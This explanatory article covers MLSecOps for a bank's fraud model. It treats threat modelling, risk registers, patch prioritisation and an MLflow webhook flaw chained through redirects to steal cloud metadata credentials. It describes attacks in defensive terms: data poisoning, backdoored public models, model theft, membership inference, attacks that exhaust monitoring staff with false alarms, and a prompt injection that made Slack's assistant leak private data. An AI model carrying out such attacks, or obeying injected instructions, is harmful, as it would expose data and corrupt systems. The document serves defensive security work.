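# Trustworthy AI as a Security Discipline: MLSecOps and Cloud Security

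## What MLSecOps is and what it has to do with trustworthy AI

MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations, is the practice of building security into every stage of making and running a machine-learning model. It covers the data that goes into the model, the model itself, the automated steps that produce and release it, and the computers that run those steps. The name and many of the methods come from DevSecOps, an older practice that does the same for ordinary software. The other methods exist because attackers can reach a machine-learning model by routes that ordinary software does not have.

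### Models, weights and rented computers

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples. Suppose a bank wants to stop fraudulent card payments. Its programmers could write rules by hand, such as refusing any large payment from a country the customer has never visited, but fraudsters would soon work them out. Instead, the bank collects several million past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent, and runs a program that adjusts a set of numbers until the model's scores match the labels as closely as possible. These numbers are called weights, adjusting them is called training, and using the finished model to score a new payment is called inference.

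For a very small model the arithmetic fits on one line. Suppose the bank looks at only three facts about a payment, and writes 1 for yes and 0 for no: the merchant is abroad (a), it is the middle of the night (n), and the customer has never paid this merchant before (m). Training might produce

z = −4 + 1.5a + 2.0n + 1.8m, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where p is the estimated probability of fraud. A payment with all three features gets z = 1.3 and p of about 0.79. If the bank refuses everything above 0.5, this payment fails. Nobody at the bank chose the number 1.8; it came out of the data. A real fraud model has far more weights than this, and an engineer who reads them learns far less.

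The bank rents the machines that do this work from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that sells computing power, storage and ready-made services over the internet. The provider handles some of the security and the bank handles the rest. Much of the bank's share is identity and access management (IAM), the rules that determine what each person or program may do in the cloud. Programs need identities as much as people do. The bank's training job, for instance, might be allowed only to read the payment records and save a finished model in one place.

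### From DevOps to MLOps

Software companies used to have separate teams for writing programs and running them. Developers wanted to release updates often and operators wanted nothing to break, so their goals conflicted. DevOps gives both teams shared goals and automates the steps from writing code to running it. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Patrick Debois and the Agile Conference of 2008. DevOps relies mainly on the CI/CD pipeline. Each time a developer submits a change, a build system merges it with everyone else's work and tests the result (continuous integration, CI), then moves the version that passes towards customers (continuous delivery or deployment, CD).

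A team that releases every day cannot wait for a security review at the end of the project, and for a while many teams shipped without one. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a whitepaper that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in August 2025, describes how attackers adapted by targeting misconfigured cloud resources, insecure dependencies (the outside packages that a program relies on) and unvetted open-source code. Flaws introduced early in a project could go unnoticed until release, when they cost more to fix. DevSecOps moves security checks earlier in development, or "left" on the usual diagram. With every change, the build system scans the source code for known kinds of mistakes, looks up the dependencies in lists of known vulnerabilities and checks the configuration against company policy.

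MLOps was developed to get models out of the laboratory and keep them useful afterwards. A data scientist can build a good fraud model without knowing how to make it answer thousands of requests a second. *MLOps Overview* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes guidance on cloud security, notes that data scientists are often not experienced software engineers, and that they usually hand the model to a machine-learning engineer who turns it into something other programs can call. The model then becomes less useful as fraudsters change their habits and customers start shopping somewhere new, because its inputs look less and less like those the team tested it on. Practitioners call this drift. MLOps automates the whole cycle of preparing data, training, testing, releasing, monitoring and retraining. An operations team usually releases an entirely new model rather than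 patching the old one as it would a program.

### The nine stages at one bank

OpenSSF divides the MLOps lifecycle into nine stages, building on a reference architecture from the telecoms company Ericsson. Other divisions exist (the Cloud Security Alliance uses four stages), but the nine-stage version is detailed enough to show where specific problems occur.

The bank begins with *planning and design*, in which the team sets the model's purpose, draws the architecture and writes down what could go wrong, such as theft of the model. In the next stage, *data engineering*, raw payment records go into cloud storage, and scheduled jobs clean them and join them to the disputes that customers file over payments they did not make. Those disputes supply the fraud labels, so the labels come from outside the bank and arrive late, sometimes by weeks.

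In *experimentation*, data scientists try different algorithms and settings and record each trial. They work in notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and comments and let the author run the code a piece at a time. The bank's team also downloads a small language model from a public website to turn merchants' names into numbers that the fraud model can use. This stage produces code and a candidate model.

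*Pipeline development and testing* turns that code into two automated sequences, one that trains a model from raw data and one that scores a payment. OpenSSF says the automated pipeline should produce models that behave like those from experimentation when given the same inputs, and it advises teams to keep a signed reference model for comparison.

*Continuous integration* tests every change to the cleaning scripts, the model code and the pipeline itself, and packages what passes. *Continuous delivery or deployment* puts those packages into use. The bank delivers both pipelines and models, deploying a new pipeline perhaps once a month and a new model every morning.

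*Continuous training* produces the new model. Each night, a job retrains the model on the day's payments and disputes, tests it on payments that were not used in training, and saves it in the model registry, which stores every version and records which one is in use. If the test scores are good enough, the new version automatically replaces yesterday's. OpenSSF lists this stage seventh, though it happens after monitoring and repeats several earlier stages.

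*Model serving* makes the model available to the bank's payment system, which sends it each payment and gets a score back before the shop's card terminal times out. *Monitoring* tracks the inputs, scores and errors. If the share of refused payments jumps overnight from 0.4% to 3%, the team has to find out whether a wave of fraud has begun or last night's model is bad. If the model is bad, the team goes back to the previous version.

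In practice, many of these stages run at the same time, and different people staff them. OpenSSF assigns a security engineer to all nine stages, a machine-learning engineer to six, and the data scientist to only two, experimentation and pipeline development. Under this plan, the data scientist, who understands the model best, is not assigned to the stages where the model is automatically retrained and released to the public.

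### What machine learning adds to software security

Much of MLSecOps is ordinary security work. The bank's storage needs access rules, its packages need updates and its network needs encryption, as they would if the bank ran a website. In *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) collected 15 risks and 27 recommended practices from the literature, and found that some of the risks were familiar and had established remedies. The risks specific to machine learning mostly concerned data and models.

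Training data determines the model's behaviour, so someone who cannot change the bank's code can still influence the model through the data. The usual tools do not detect this. OpenSSF gives the example of a static scanner, a program that checks source code for errors. It will flag a dangerous command or an overly broad file permission, but not training code that fails to normalise its inputs or an evaluation script too weak to produce meaningful results. Inspecting the finished model does not help much either, because current explanation techniques are poor at revealing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an attacker's chosen trigger is present. OpenSSF also notes that many defences work only some of the time, so an attacker who can try often enough has a fair chance of getting past them.

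The model file is itself an asset. A thief who copies it gets the result of the bank's data collection and training, and can test attacks on it in private. An intruder who replaces it controls which payments go through. Even someone who can only send queries may be able to find out whether a particular person's records were in the training data, an attack called membership inference. OpenSSF found that the common open-source security tools, which were built for code and packages, do not adequately cover model weights or the history of training data.

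Suppose the bank's nightly retraining lowers its small model's weight on unfamiliar merchants from 1.8 to 0.3. The payment that scored 0.79 yesterday now scores 0.45 and goes through. No programmer has changed the code, so colleagues have nothing to review and the scans that DevSecOps attaches to code changes don't run. The new weight may be right, perhaps because customers have started using a new online shop. But someone may also have gradually shifted it with small payments and false labels. OpenSSF advises treating every training run as a possible point of entry. It concedes that frequent runs leave little room for human review, so the checks have to be automatic as well.

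The last difference is in working habits. Allie Howe (2025), in *How to Build Trustworthy AI*, a conference talk for AI engineers, argued that DevSecOps misses much of machine learning because its scanners sit in the CI/CD pipeline, while data scientists work in notebooks and in Databricks, a cloud platform for data analysis. Passwords and access keys left in a notebook can escape every scan. Howe, who acts as outside security chief for client companies, somewhat overstates the contrast, since a team that follows the nine stages does send its code through continuous integration before release. But the scanners do miss the experimentation that happens before that step, often with real customer data and working credentials.

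### Definitions, and two sources of confusion

MLSecOps has no generally accepted definition. Calefato and his co-authors looked for one in 2024. They searched Google Scholar for academic work and Google for everything else, picked out 60 promising results, and kept the 13 that gave practical advice on securing a machine-learning pipeline. Twelve of these were blog posts and technical articles. The other, an academic paper by Xinrui Zhang and Jason Jaskolka, uses the name SecMLOps and defines it as "the explicit consideration and integration of security within the whole MLOps life cycle". One of the practitioners' articles compares MLSecOps, which is about "securing machine learning models and processes", with its parent field, DevSecOps, which is about securing the development and delivery of software. Another refers to processes, tools and practices that address "the unique challenges of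 securing ML models at scale".

Calefato and colleagues had only thirteen documents to draw on, which they took as a sign that knowledge of the subject was at an early stage. The definitions they found differ mainly in scope. The academic one refers to the lifecycle without specifying what falls inside it. The first practitioner's definition includes the privacy of training data and the infrastructure under the model, and the second includes the model and its supporting systems.

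Later publications add detail to the idea and mostly agree on its substance. The Cloud Security Alliance wants MLSecOps to protect the confidentiality, integrity, availability and traceability of data, software and models. Two years after the review, Zhang and colleagues kept the name SecMLOps and widened the idea to include people and governance, with eight job roles that each carry security duties. Broadly, these publications agree that MLSecOps applies the approach of DevSecOps to machine learning, and covers data, models, pipelines and the infrastructure they run on. Practitioners disagree about whether that needs its own name.

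It is less clear how far the term applies to newer kinds of AI. Companies that run large language models, the technology behind chatbots, often call the work LLMOps, and those that run AI agents, which plan several steps ahead and use other software as tools, call it AgentOps. A team with a fraud model tracks versions of data and weights, while a team with an agent also has to track prompts, memory and connections to tools. The Cloud Security Alliance proposes to include all of this in MLOps because language models are machine learning too. This keeps the terminology simple and helps agent owners apply the older lessons about data and access. OpenSSF instead wrote mainly about classic models because it thought the attention to generative AI had left them without a guide.

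MLSecOps is easy to confuse with the use of machine learning for security work, which is a separate field. The bank's fraud model belongs to that other field, as does a program that spots intruders on a network or sorts suspicious emails. MLSecOps is the work of protecting such models, or any others, from attack. The bank needs it because fraudsters have a reason to attack the model that catches them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two fields in its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on the US government, the draft has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. MLSecOps falls under the first of these.

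### What "trustworthy" means

People who sell or practise AI security often describe their goal as trustworthy AI, which Howe defines as AI security plus AI safety. Security is the question "how does the outside world harm my AI application", and safety is the question of how the application harms the world. Her example of a security failure is from 2024, when someone got Slack's AI assistant to leak data from private channels by means of a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that the model reads. Her example of a safety failure is from 2025, when an AI-voiced Darth Vader in the video game Fortnite made racist remarks to players. At the bank, a fraudster who harms the model by corrupting its training data causes a security failure. If the model keeps refusing honest customers from one part of town, that is a safety failure, and it can happen without any attacker.

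Howe divides the work into three phases. While a team builds an application, it practises MLSecOps, which she defines as scanning models for hidden code, finding out who made them and with what data, and looking for exposed passwords. During testing, the team does red teaming, in which people or programs attack the application and check whether it will produce harmful content. Once the application is live, runtime protection inspects inputs and outputs and blocks any that should not get through. Howe's use of MLSecOps is narrower than OpenSSF's, whose nine stages include serving and monitoring.

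If a company could afford only one of the three parts, Howe would choose runtime protection because it is quick to install, while red teaming takes time and retraining a model in response costs money. This is sensible advice for a chatbot that takes free text from strangers, but it suits the bank less well. A filter on incoming payments would not detect that last night's training data was false, so the bank would do better to spend money on the pipeline first.

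NIST uses a longer list. In January 2023 it published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) sets out seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, with security and resilience counted together as one. A concept note on critical infrastructure that NIST released in April 2026 still relied on these characteristics. The list may change, as NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor for public comment in December.

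The table gives each characteristic in NIST's sense and then sets it against what security work could do for the bank.

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | What security work can supply at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job and keeps doing it | Keeps attackers from degrading the model; cannot make a poor model accurate |
| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Provides monitoring and a way back to an older version; does not decide what harm is acceptable |
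| Secure and resilient | The system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability, and recovers from unexpected events | Most of it |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get suitable information about the system, and someone answers for its results | Supplies logs and records of where data and models came from; does not give a refused customer a person to complain to |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached a result and what the result means | Very little |
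| Privacy-enhanced | The system respects people's control over information about themselves | Restricts and encrypts access; does not settle whether the bank should hold the data at all |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The system's makers deal with harmful bias and discrimination | Can stop an attacker from adding bias; does nothing about bias in honest data |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, so MLSecOps cannot make a system trustworthy through security alone. A fraud model that misses half the fraud is not trustworthy, even if it is perfectly protected. NIST also lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among the undesirable results and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

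There is more overlap than the table's short entries show. If the bank doesn't know which data went into last night's model, it cannot investigate either an attack or a complaint of unfair treatment. NIST similarly says that records of where training data came from can help with transparency and accountability. An accuracy figure is also of little use if someone could have altered the model after the test. Security work does not make a model accurate or fair, but an auditor measuring either property needs to know that the model being tested is the same one that is scoring payments.

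The characteristics can also conflict with each other. Zhang and colleagues tried their framework on a pedestrian detection system and reported trade-offs between security measures and the system's performance. NIST mentions privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data is scarce. When a customer asks the bank why a payment failed, a full answer serves transparency but also tells a fraudster what to change next time. According to NIST, analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but the choice depends on the values at stake and needs to be justified openly. At the bank, that choice belongs to management as much as to the security team.

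## How teams list threats and rank the risks

Teams cannot defend every part of a machine-learning system equally well, so they must decide which attacks to prepare for. Security engineers start with threat modelling, a structured way of listing what an attacker could do to a system, and then estimate how likely and how harmful each attack would be. OpenSSF places this work in planning and design, the first of its nine stages. It advises teams to set minimum controls before they assess individual risks.

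### Threat modelling, step by step

The work begins with a list of assets. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) defines an asset as anything valuable, physical or logical, that an organisation owns. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a threat exploits the flaw to damage the asset. At the bank from the previous section, the obvious assets are the payment records and the fraud model's weights. The fraud labels, the model registry and the keys that programs use also belong on the list. So does the scoring service, because card payments stall if it stops. OpenSSF adds that the training scripts may be worth more than the model they produce.

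Next, the team draws a diagram of how data moves. At the bank, one line runs from the shop's terminal to the fraud model and back. Another follows a copy of each payment through cleaning and nightly training to the registry, and then to the scoring service. A side branch shows where the downloaded language model enters. Free tools such as Threat Dragon help with the diagram, but they weren't designed for machine learning. OpenSSF warns that a plan can easily leave out any check on a downloaded model.

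On the diagram the team marks every trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from someone the bank trusts less to something it trusts more. Tidjon and Khomh describe access with a function that takes an asset and an entity (a person or program) and returns the entity's rights. Some of the bank's entries would be

AC(payment records, training job) = read, AC(model registry, training job) = write, AC(fraud labels, any cardholder) = write.

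Customers' disputes supply the bank's fraud labels, so in effect every cardholder can write to the training data. The bank never meant to grant this access, and a team that only checks permissions in its cloud account will miss it.

Permissions in different tools can also combine to create security risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) gives the example of a user with few rights in the system that stores data versions but high rights in the CI/CD platform. This user can change which model goes live without touching the data.

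At each boundary, the team asks what could go wrong and who could cause it. A fraudster outside the bank sees only whether a payment goes through, which researchers call a black-box setting. An employee may know the model's design and have access to its training data (white-box), and a former employee may remember some of this information (grey-box). The team then chooses a response to each threat that seems realistic.

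The bank does not have to repeat this exercise each time the model's weights change overnight, because the diagram stays the same until somebody adds a data source, a tool or a new use for the scores. In a company with many teams, even those changes add up. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, points to an account of how the travel company TUI uses Amazon's AI service Bedrock to scale threat modelling to more than 100 teams. Software can suggest threats from a diagram, but a person still has to make sure the diagram includes the cardholders.

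### STRIDE, the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS

People who list threats from memory tend to name the attacks they have read about lately. A catalogue of threats makes the search more systematic. Microsoft engineers devised one such catalogue, STRIDE, in the late 1990s. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of failure, and the team considers all six at each boundary.

| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example at the bank |
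|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or program | An intruder with a stolen key poses as the training job |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | An intruder swaps the model file in the registry |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because no record proves it | Nobody can tell who released last night's model |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who should not see it | A notebook full of card payments sits in open storage |
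| Denial of service | The system stops or slows down | A flood of requests delays scores until card terminals time out |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains more rights than the bank granted | A user of the CI/CD platform takes control of the live model |

STRIDE suits the ordinary parts of the pipeline but works less well against people who break none of the system's rules. A fraudster who files false disputes under their own name impersonates nobody and uses the form as the bank intended. One who splits a large purchase into small ones to keep the fraud score low doesn't tamper with anything. An analyst can list false disputes under tampering, but has to think of them without help from STRIDE's categories.

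The Machine Learning Security Top 10 supplies such ideas. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of risks to web applications, and OpenSSF uses the 2023 edition. Five of the ten entries concern how the model is built. Data poisoning corrupts the training data. Model skewing uses a feedback loop, such as the bank's disputes, to gradually distort the model's outputs, and model poisoning alters the weights or settings directly. In a transfer learning attack, the victim builds on a public model in which someone has hidden a backdoor. Supply-chain attacks come through third-party code, data or models.

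The other five mostly concern the live model. An attacker can craft inputs that the model misjudges (input manipulation), reconstruct training data from its answers (model inversion), or corrupt its outputs or overload the service (output integrity attack). The last two, membership inference and model theft, came up in the previous section.

A public database called ATLAS collects evidence on whether attackers really do these things, which neither list covers. It is run by MITRE, a non-profit that manages research centres for the US government. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point) and technique (how they do it), and includes case studies. An attack on the bank might begin with reconnaissance, in which the attacker reads the data scientists' blog posts and research papers. Next comes resource development, in which the attacker obtains ready-made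 attack software. A team that follows this sequence can look for chances to interrupt the attack before the first strange payment arrives.

ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. Version 5.1.0 had 84 techniques and 42 case studies by November, and version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so any count soon goes out of date. Much of the new material is about AI agents and language models and matters less for a fraud model. But Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group were among the contributors, and MITRE publishes a separate framework on how fraudsters operate.

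Each technique has had a maturity grade since version 5.0.0, and these grades are more useful to the bank than the totals. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher grades are for techniques that have been demonstrated on realistic systems or used by real attackers.

ATLAS is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. When Tidjon and Khomh collected 89 attack scenarios in 2022, only 15 came from ATLAS, and the rest included threats that ATLAS did not yet document. The database has grown a lot since then, but it still depends on victims reporting attacks. A bank that loses money to a manipulated fraud model has little reason to report it, so a technique with no case study may be either rare or unreported.

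A ready-made threat model for the whole pipeline would save each team from combining these catalogues itself. The Cloud Security Alliance planned to publish one in 2025. Its draft *MLOps Threat Model* was open for review until 17 April 2026, and reviewers could add threats, risks and mitigations for each stage of the lifecycle. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) maps ATLAS techniques to the phases of MLOps, with examples from real incidents and from exercises in which security staff play the attacker.

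### Which threats arise at which stage

OpenSSF has mapped the OWASP list to its nine stages. The table also lists the roles OpenSSF assigns to each stage, except the security engineer, who works on all of them.

| Stage | OWASP threats | Roles besides the security engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | All ten | Solution architect, machine-learning engineer |
| Data engineering | Data poisoning, supply chain, model skewing | Data engineer |
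| Experimentation | Supply chain, transfer learning, model poisoning | Data scientist |
| Pipeline development and testing | Data poisoning, supply chain, model poisoning | Data scientist, software developer, test engineer |
| Continuous integration | Supply chain | Machine-learning engineer, test engineer, infrastructure engineer |
| Continuous delivery or deployment | Supply chain, model poisoning | Machine-learning engineer, infrastructure engineer |
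| Continuous training | Data poisoning, supply chain, model skewing, model poisoning (only where several parties train a shared model) | Machine-learning engineer |
| Model serving | Input manipulation, model inversion, membership inference, model theft, supply chain, output integrity | Machine-learning engineer |
| Monitoring | Input manipulation, data poisoning, model skewing, output integrity | Machine-learning engineer |

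Supply-chain attacks appear at eight of the nine stages because almost every stage takes in something an outsider made or an earlier stage saved. For example, a data scientist installs a charting package that secretly copies out the training data. The build system fetches a malicious package because its name resembles an internal package's. An insider swaps the starting weights for a slightly altered version just before the nightly retraining, and the job runs as normal.

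The entry also recurs because OpenSSF uses the term broadly. In one of its examples, an attacker edits a configuration file so that 70% of the training data comes from the less reliable of two sources, up from half. The usual validation may miss the change because both sources have passed their checks and the data itself is unchanged. Many engineers would call this tampering. At deployment, "supply-chain attack" and "model poisoning" describe nearly the same event, in which a corrupted model goes live in place of the tested one. The number of times a threat appears in the table therefore doesn't indicate how dangerous it is.

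A stage with few listed threats is not necessarily safe. Continuous integration has only one, but a malicious package introduced there can reach both the training and scoring pipelines. Monitoring has no supply-chain entry, and the bank should add one because monitoring tools are also third-party software. OpenSSF describes a subtler attack on monitoring, in which the attacker keeps sending statistically extreme but harmless inputs, triggering repeated false alarms until the staff stop paying attention.

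### From a threat to a ranked risk

To decide which threats to address first, the team keeps a risk register, a table that records each threat's likelihood and impact, who owns it, and what the bank will do about it. The bank can reduce a risk with a control, such as signing its model files so that a replaced file fails verification. It can transfer part of the cost through insurance, though it remains accountable to its customers. It can avoid the risk, for instance by no longer using the downloaded language model. Or it can accept the risk, in which case someone with authority signs off on it and sets a date to review it.

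Suppose the team is comparing two threats (all the figures are invented). An intruder might swap the model in the registry for one that approves the intruder's cards. The team expects this once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, at a cost of $4 million. False disputes are likelier and cheaper, at 0.4 times a year and $300,000 each time. Expected yearly loss is frequency multiplied by the cost of one event:

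model swap: 0.05 × $4,000,000 = $200,000

false disputes: 0.4 × $300,000 = $120,000

The model swap ranks first. The team estimates that signing would stop four swaps out of five, which would cut the expected loss to $40,000 a year. That would save $160,000 a year, and signing costs $60,000 a year, for a net gain of $100,000. For false disputes, the team could keep disputes from new customers out of the training data until staff have reviewed them. If this halves the loss and costs $30,000 a year, the net gain is $30,000.

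The estimate of 0.05 is the weak point because nobody publishes reliable statistics on how often intruders swap models. It could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Swaps per year | Expected loss without signing | Expected loss with signing | Saving after the $60,000 cost | Threat with the larger expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | +$1,540,000 | Model swap |
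| 0.05 | $200,000 | $40,000 | +$100,000 | Model swap |
| 0.005 | $20,000 | $4,000 | −$44,000 | False disputes |

If swaps are ten times rarer than the team thought, the ranking flips. False disputes then cost six times as much as swaps in an average year, and signing costs more than it saves.

However, the team only needs to judge whether the rate of swaps is above or below two thresholds. A swap outranks false disputes if it happens more than 0.03 times a year ($120,000 / $4,000,000), or about once in 33 years. Signing pays for itself if swaps happen more than 0.019 times a year, or about once in 53 years. To place the bank's rate, the team can find out how many people and programs can write to the registry, and whether anyone would notice a change.

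Expected loss also leaves things out. In the last row of the table, false disputes cost more on average, but a small bank might survive a $300,000 loss every two or three years and fail after a single $4 million loss. Signing also protects against other swaps, such as the altered starting weights, so counting its whole cost against one threat understates its value. And if the bank holds back new customers' disputes, the model learns about new kinds of fraud later. OpenSSF lists such conflicts between goals, and the difficulty of measuring AI risks, among the reasons AI risk assessment is hard.

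### Who owns a risk

OpenSSF's roles only partly help fill in the register's "owner" column, because they show who works on each stage, not who is accountable for a loss. False disputes enter during data engineering, which is the data engineer's stage. They change the model during continuous training and cost the bank money during serving, which are both the machine-learning engineer's stages. The roles don't include the department that handles disputes. Patel and colleagues make the related criticism that most earlier surveys treat the phases as independent, even though early decisions shape later risks.

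Because the security engineer is the only person present at every stage, they may end up responsible for the risks by default. This would be a mistake at the bank, because the engineer can explain what a false dispute does to the model but has no authority to hire people to check disputes or to decide that the bank will refuse more payments.

OpenSSF also describes several roles that it doesn't assign to any stage, including the security governance lead, who defines what counts as "secure enough", and the cloud administrator, who sets up the infrastructure for training and serving. It deliberately leaves out executives to concentrate on technical roles, although accepting a possible loss of $4 million is an executive's decision. Patel and colleagues cover a wider range, with 19 roles across business, infrastructure, data and software, including a product manager and a business analyst.

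The bank could sensibly make the head of card fraud the owner of the false-dispute risk, with a budget to manage it. The data engineer would run the control, and the security engineer would test it. The head of the machine-learning platform would own the risk of a swapped model. The machine-learning engineer would run the signing, and the cloud administrator would limit who can write to the registry.

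### Which software flaws to patch first

Teams need a quicker method for known software flaws, because there are too many to discuss one by one. Sorting them by severity is not enough. The usual severity score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10. In its basic form, it rates how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. The basic score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or whether the vulnerable machine is on the open internet or behind several layers of protection.

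CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ordered federal agencies in June to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let low-risk ones wait. Its directive, BOD 26-04, relies on four questions, which Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, sets out:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable machine?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
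- Does a successful attack give total or only partial control of the machine?

Each of the four questions has two possible answers, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* has a table of deadlines for the 16 combinations. The deadlines range from three to 60 days, though agencies can leave the least urgent flaws until the machine's next major upgrade. Under the earlier rules, every flaw in the catalogue had the same time limit, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. It gives two examples of the new deadlines from August 2026. A flaw that let attackers run code remotely on Microsoft's SQL Server got three days. A flaw in a Linux component called libuser got two weeks, because attackers can use it only if they are already on the machine.

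The directive binds only US federal agencies, but CISA encourages others to follow it. Suppose the bank finds the same exploited flaw on two machines. One runs MLflow, a common tool for recording experiments, and a careless setting has left it open to the internet. The other runs the nightly training job on a closed network. The bank should deal with the MLflow machine first. The quickest step may be to take it off the internet, which can also extend the patch deadline. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that this step can move 76.7% of a machine's flaws to longer deadlines. The advice is sound, though Tenable has an interest in the result because it sells software for finding exposed machines.

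In the most urgent cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch. Under CISA's guidance, they collect evidence before patching, because the contents of a computer's memory disappear when it is switched off.

The weakness of ranking by known exploitation is that a flaw enters the catalogue only after attackers have used it. That delay matters more as attacks speed up. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 1 December, describes numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The agents target the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached the same conclusion in November, in a passage that Whitehouse (2026) quotes in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. The four questions therefore still identify the right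 flaws, but a bank that waits for the catalogue has less time to act. Of the four factors those questions cover, the bank can change only its exposure in advance.

A patch queue covers only flaws in published software. CISA's catalogue will never list the cardholders' ability to write training labels or a training job with too many permissions in the bank's cloud account, so the bank has to find both from its own diagram.

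## The cloud infrastructure under the pipeline

The bank rents most of the components on its diagram, including storage for payment records, machines for the nightly training job, and a server for the model registry. An attacker who gets into one of them doesn't need to know anything about machine learning. With the right credentials, they can copy or replace the fraud model using ordinary file commands, or ignore the model and use the computing power for free. At this layer, MLSecOps and cloud security are the same work and rely on access roles, network rules, patches and logs.

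Machine learning makes some of the work of securing cloud infrastructure harder. A training system often has access to the data, the weights and the passwords for several outside services at once, and it runs on processors expensive enough to be worth hijacking. Data scientists also install much of the software themselves and may keep its default settings.

### Who secures what

Cloud companies call the division of duties between provider and customer shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The customer decides who gets access and which data goes in. The other duties depend on what the customer buys, and the bank might buy three services. It rents plain virtual machines to run MLflow, the experiment-recording tool from the previous section. It trains the fraud model on a managed machine-learning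 platform, where the provider installs and runs the training software. It also uses a vendor's large language model, through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), to draft letters about disputes.

| | Rented machines | Managed platform | Model behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Bank stores, encrypts and restricts it | Bank chooses the data and its readers; provider runs the storage | Bank decides what to send; provider keeps or deletes it under the contract |
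| Identity | Bank sets up every account, role and key | Bank sets the roles; provider enforces them | Bank guards its API key and decides which staff and programs may use it |
| Patching | Bank patches the operating system, MLflow and all packages | Provider patches the platform; bank patches its own code and packages | Provider patches the service; bank patches the program that calls it |
| Weights | Bank protects them | Bank decides who can read or replace them; provider protects the storage | Provider protects them |
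| Logs | Bank collects them from its machines; provider records changes to the cloud account | Provider produces them; bank switches them on, keeps them and reads them | Provider logs its own systems; bank logs what it sent and received |

Contracts vary in the details, especially on how long an API vendor keeps the text it receives.

On a managed platform, the provider does much of the patching, but the bank still does most of the identity management. Patel and colleagues cite research by IBM's X-Force security team on three such platforms: Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI. An attacker with valid credentials could poison the training data, steal the data or the model, and misuse the live pipeline. Even perfect patching by the provider would not keep this attacker out, because the credentials are genuine.

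Renting machines leaves the customer with the most security work, and problems often start with default settings. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, describes a recurring pattern in which the makers of AI software assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. At the bank, the operator may be a data scientist who assumes that the cloud provider has secured the network, although the provider's contract assigns that job to the bank.

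### The MLflow flaw of August 2026

MLflow, which often hosts the model registry, is open-source software with more than 60 million downloads a month. On 17 August 2026, a serious flaw in it entered the public list of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-64849. Attackers exploited it to steal cloud credentials by chaining three weaknesses.

First, anyone who could reach a default MLflow server could use its webhook functions without logging in, according to the developers' advisory cited in Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. A webhook is a message that a program sends to a chosen web address when something happens. The bank might use one to post a note in a chat channel whenever a new model enters the registry. MLflow also has a test function that sends a trial message and shows the reply.

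Second, MLflow checked a webhook's web address only once. The check was meant to stop people from pointing a webhook at the company's internal systems. But a web server can answer a request with a redirect, an instruction to go to a different address, and MLflow followed redirects without checking the new address. An attacker could enter the address of a server they controlled, pass the check, and have that server redirect MLflow to an internal system. NIST's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026) also describes another way around the check. MLflow looked up the numerical address behind a web name once for the check and again before sending the request, so an attacker who controlled the name could supply a harmless address the first time and an internal one the second. Either way, MLflow showed the attacker the internal system's reply. Security engineers call this type of flaw server-side request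 forgery, because the attacker gets a server to make requests on their behalf.

The third weakness was in the cloud machine. Programs on a rented machine need credentials to read storage or save files. So that customers don't have to put passwords in configuration files, providers let each machine query a metadata service at a fixed internal address, which returns facts about the machine and temporary credentials for its role. Only the machine itself can reach the service. In its simplest form, the service requires no other proof of identity, so it also accepts requests that MLflow sends from the machine for an attacker.

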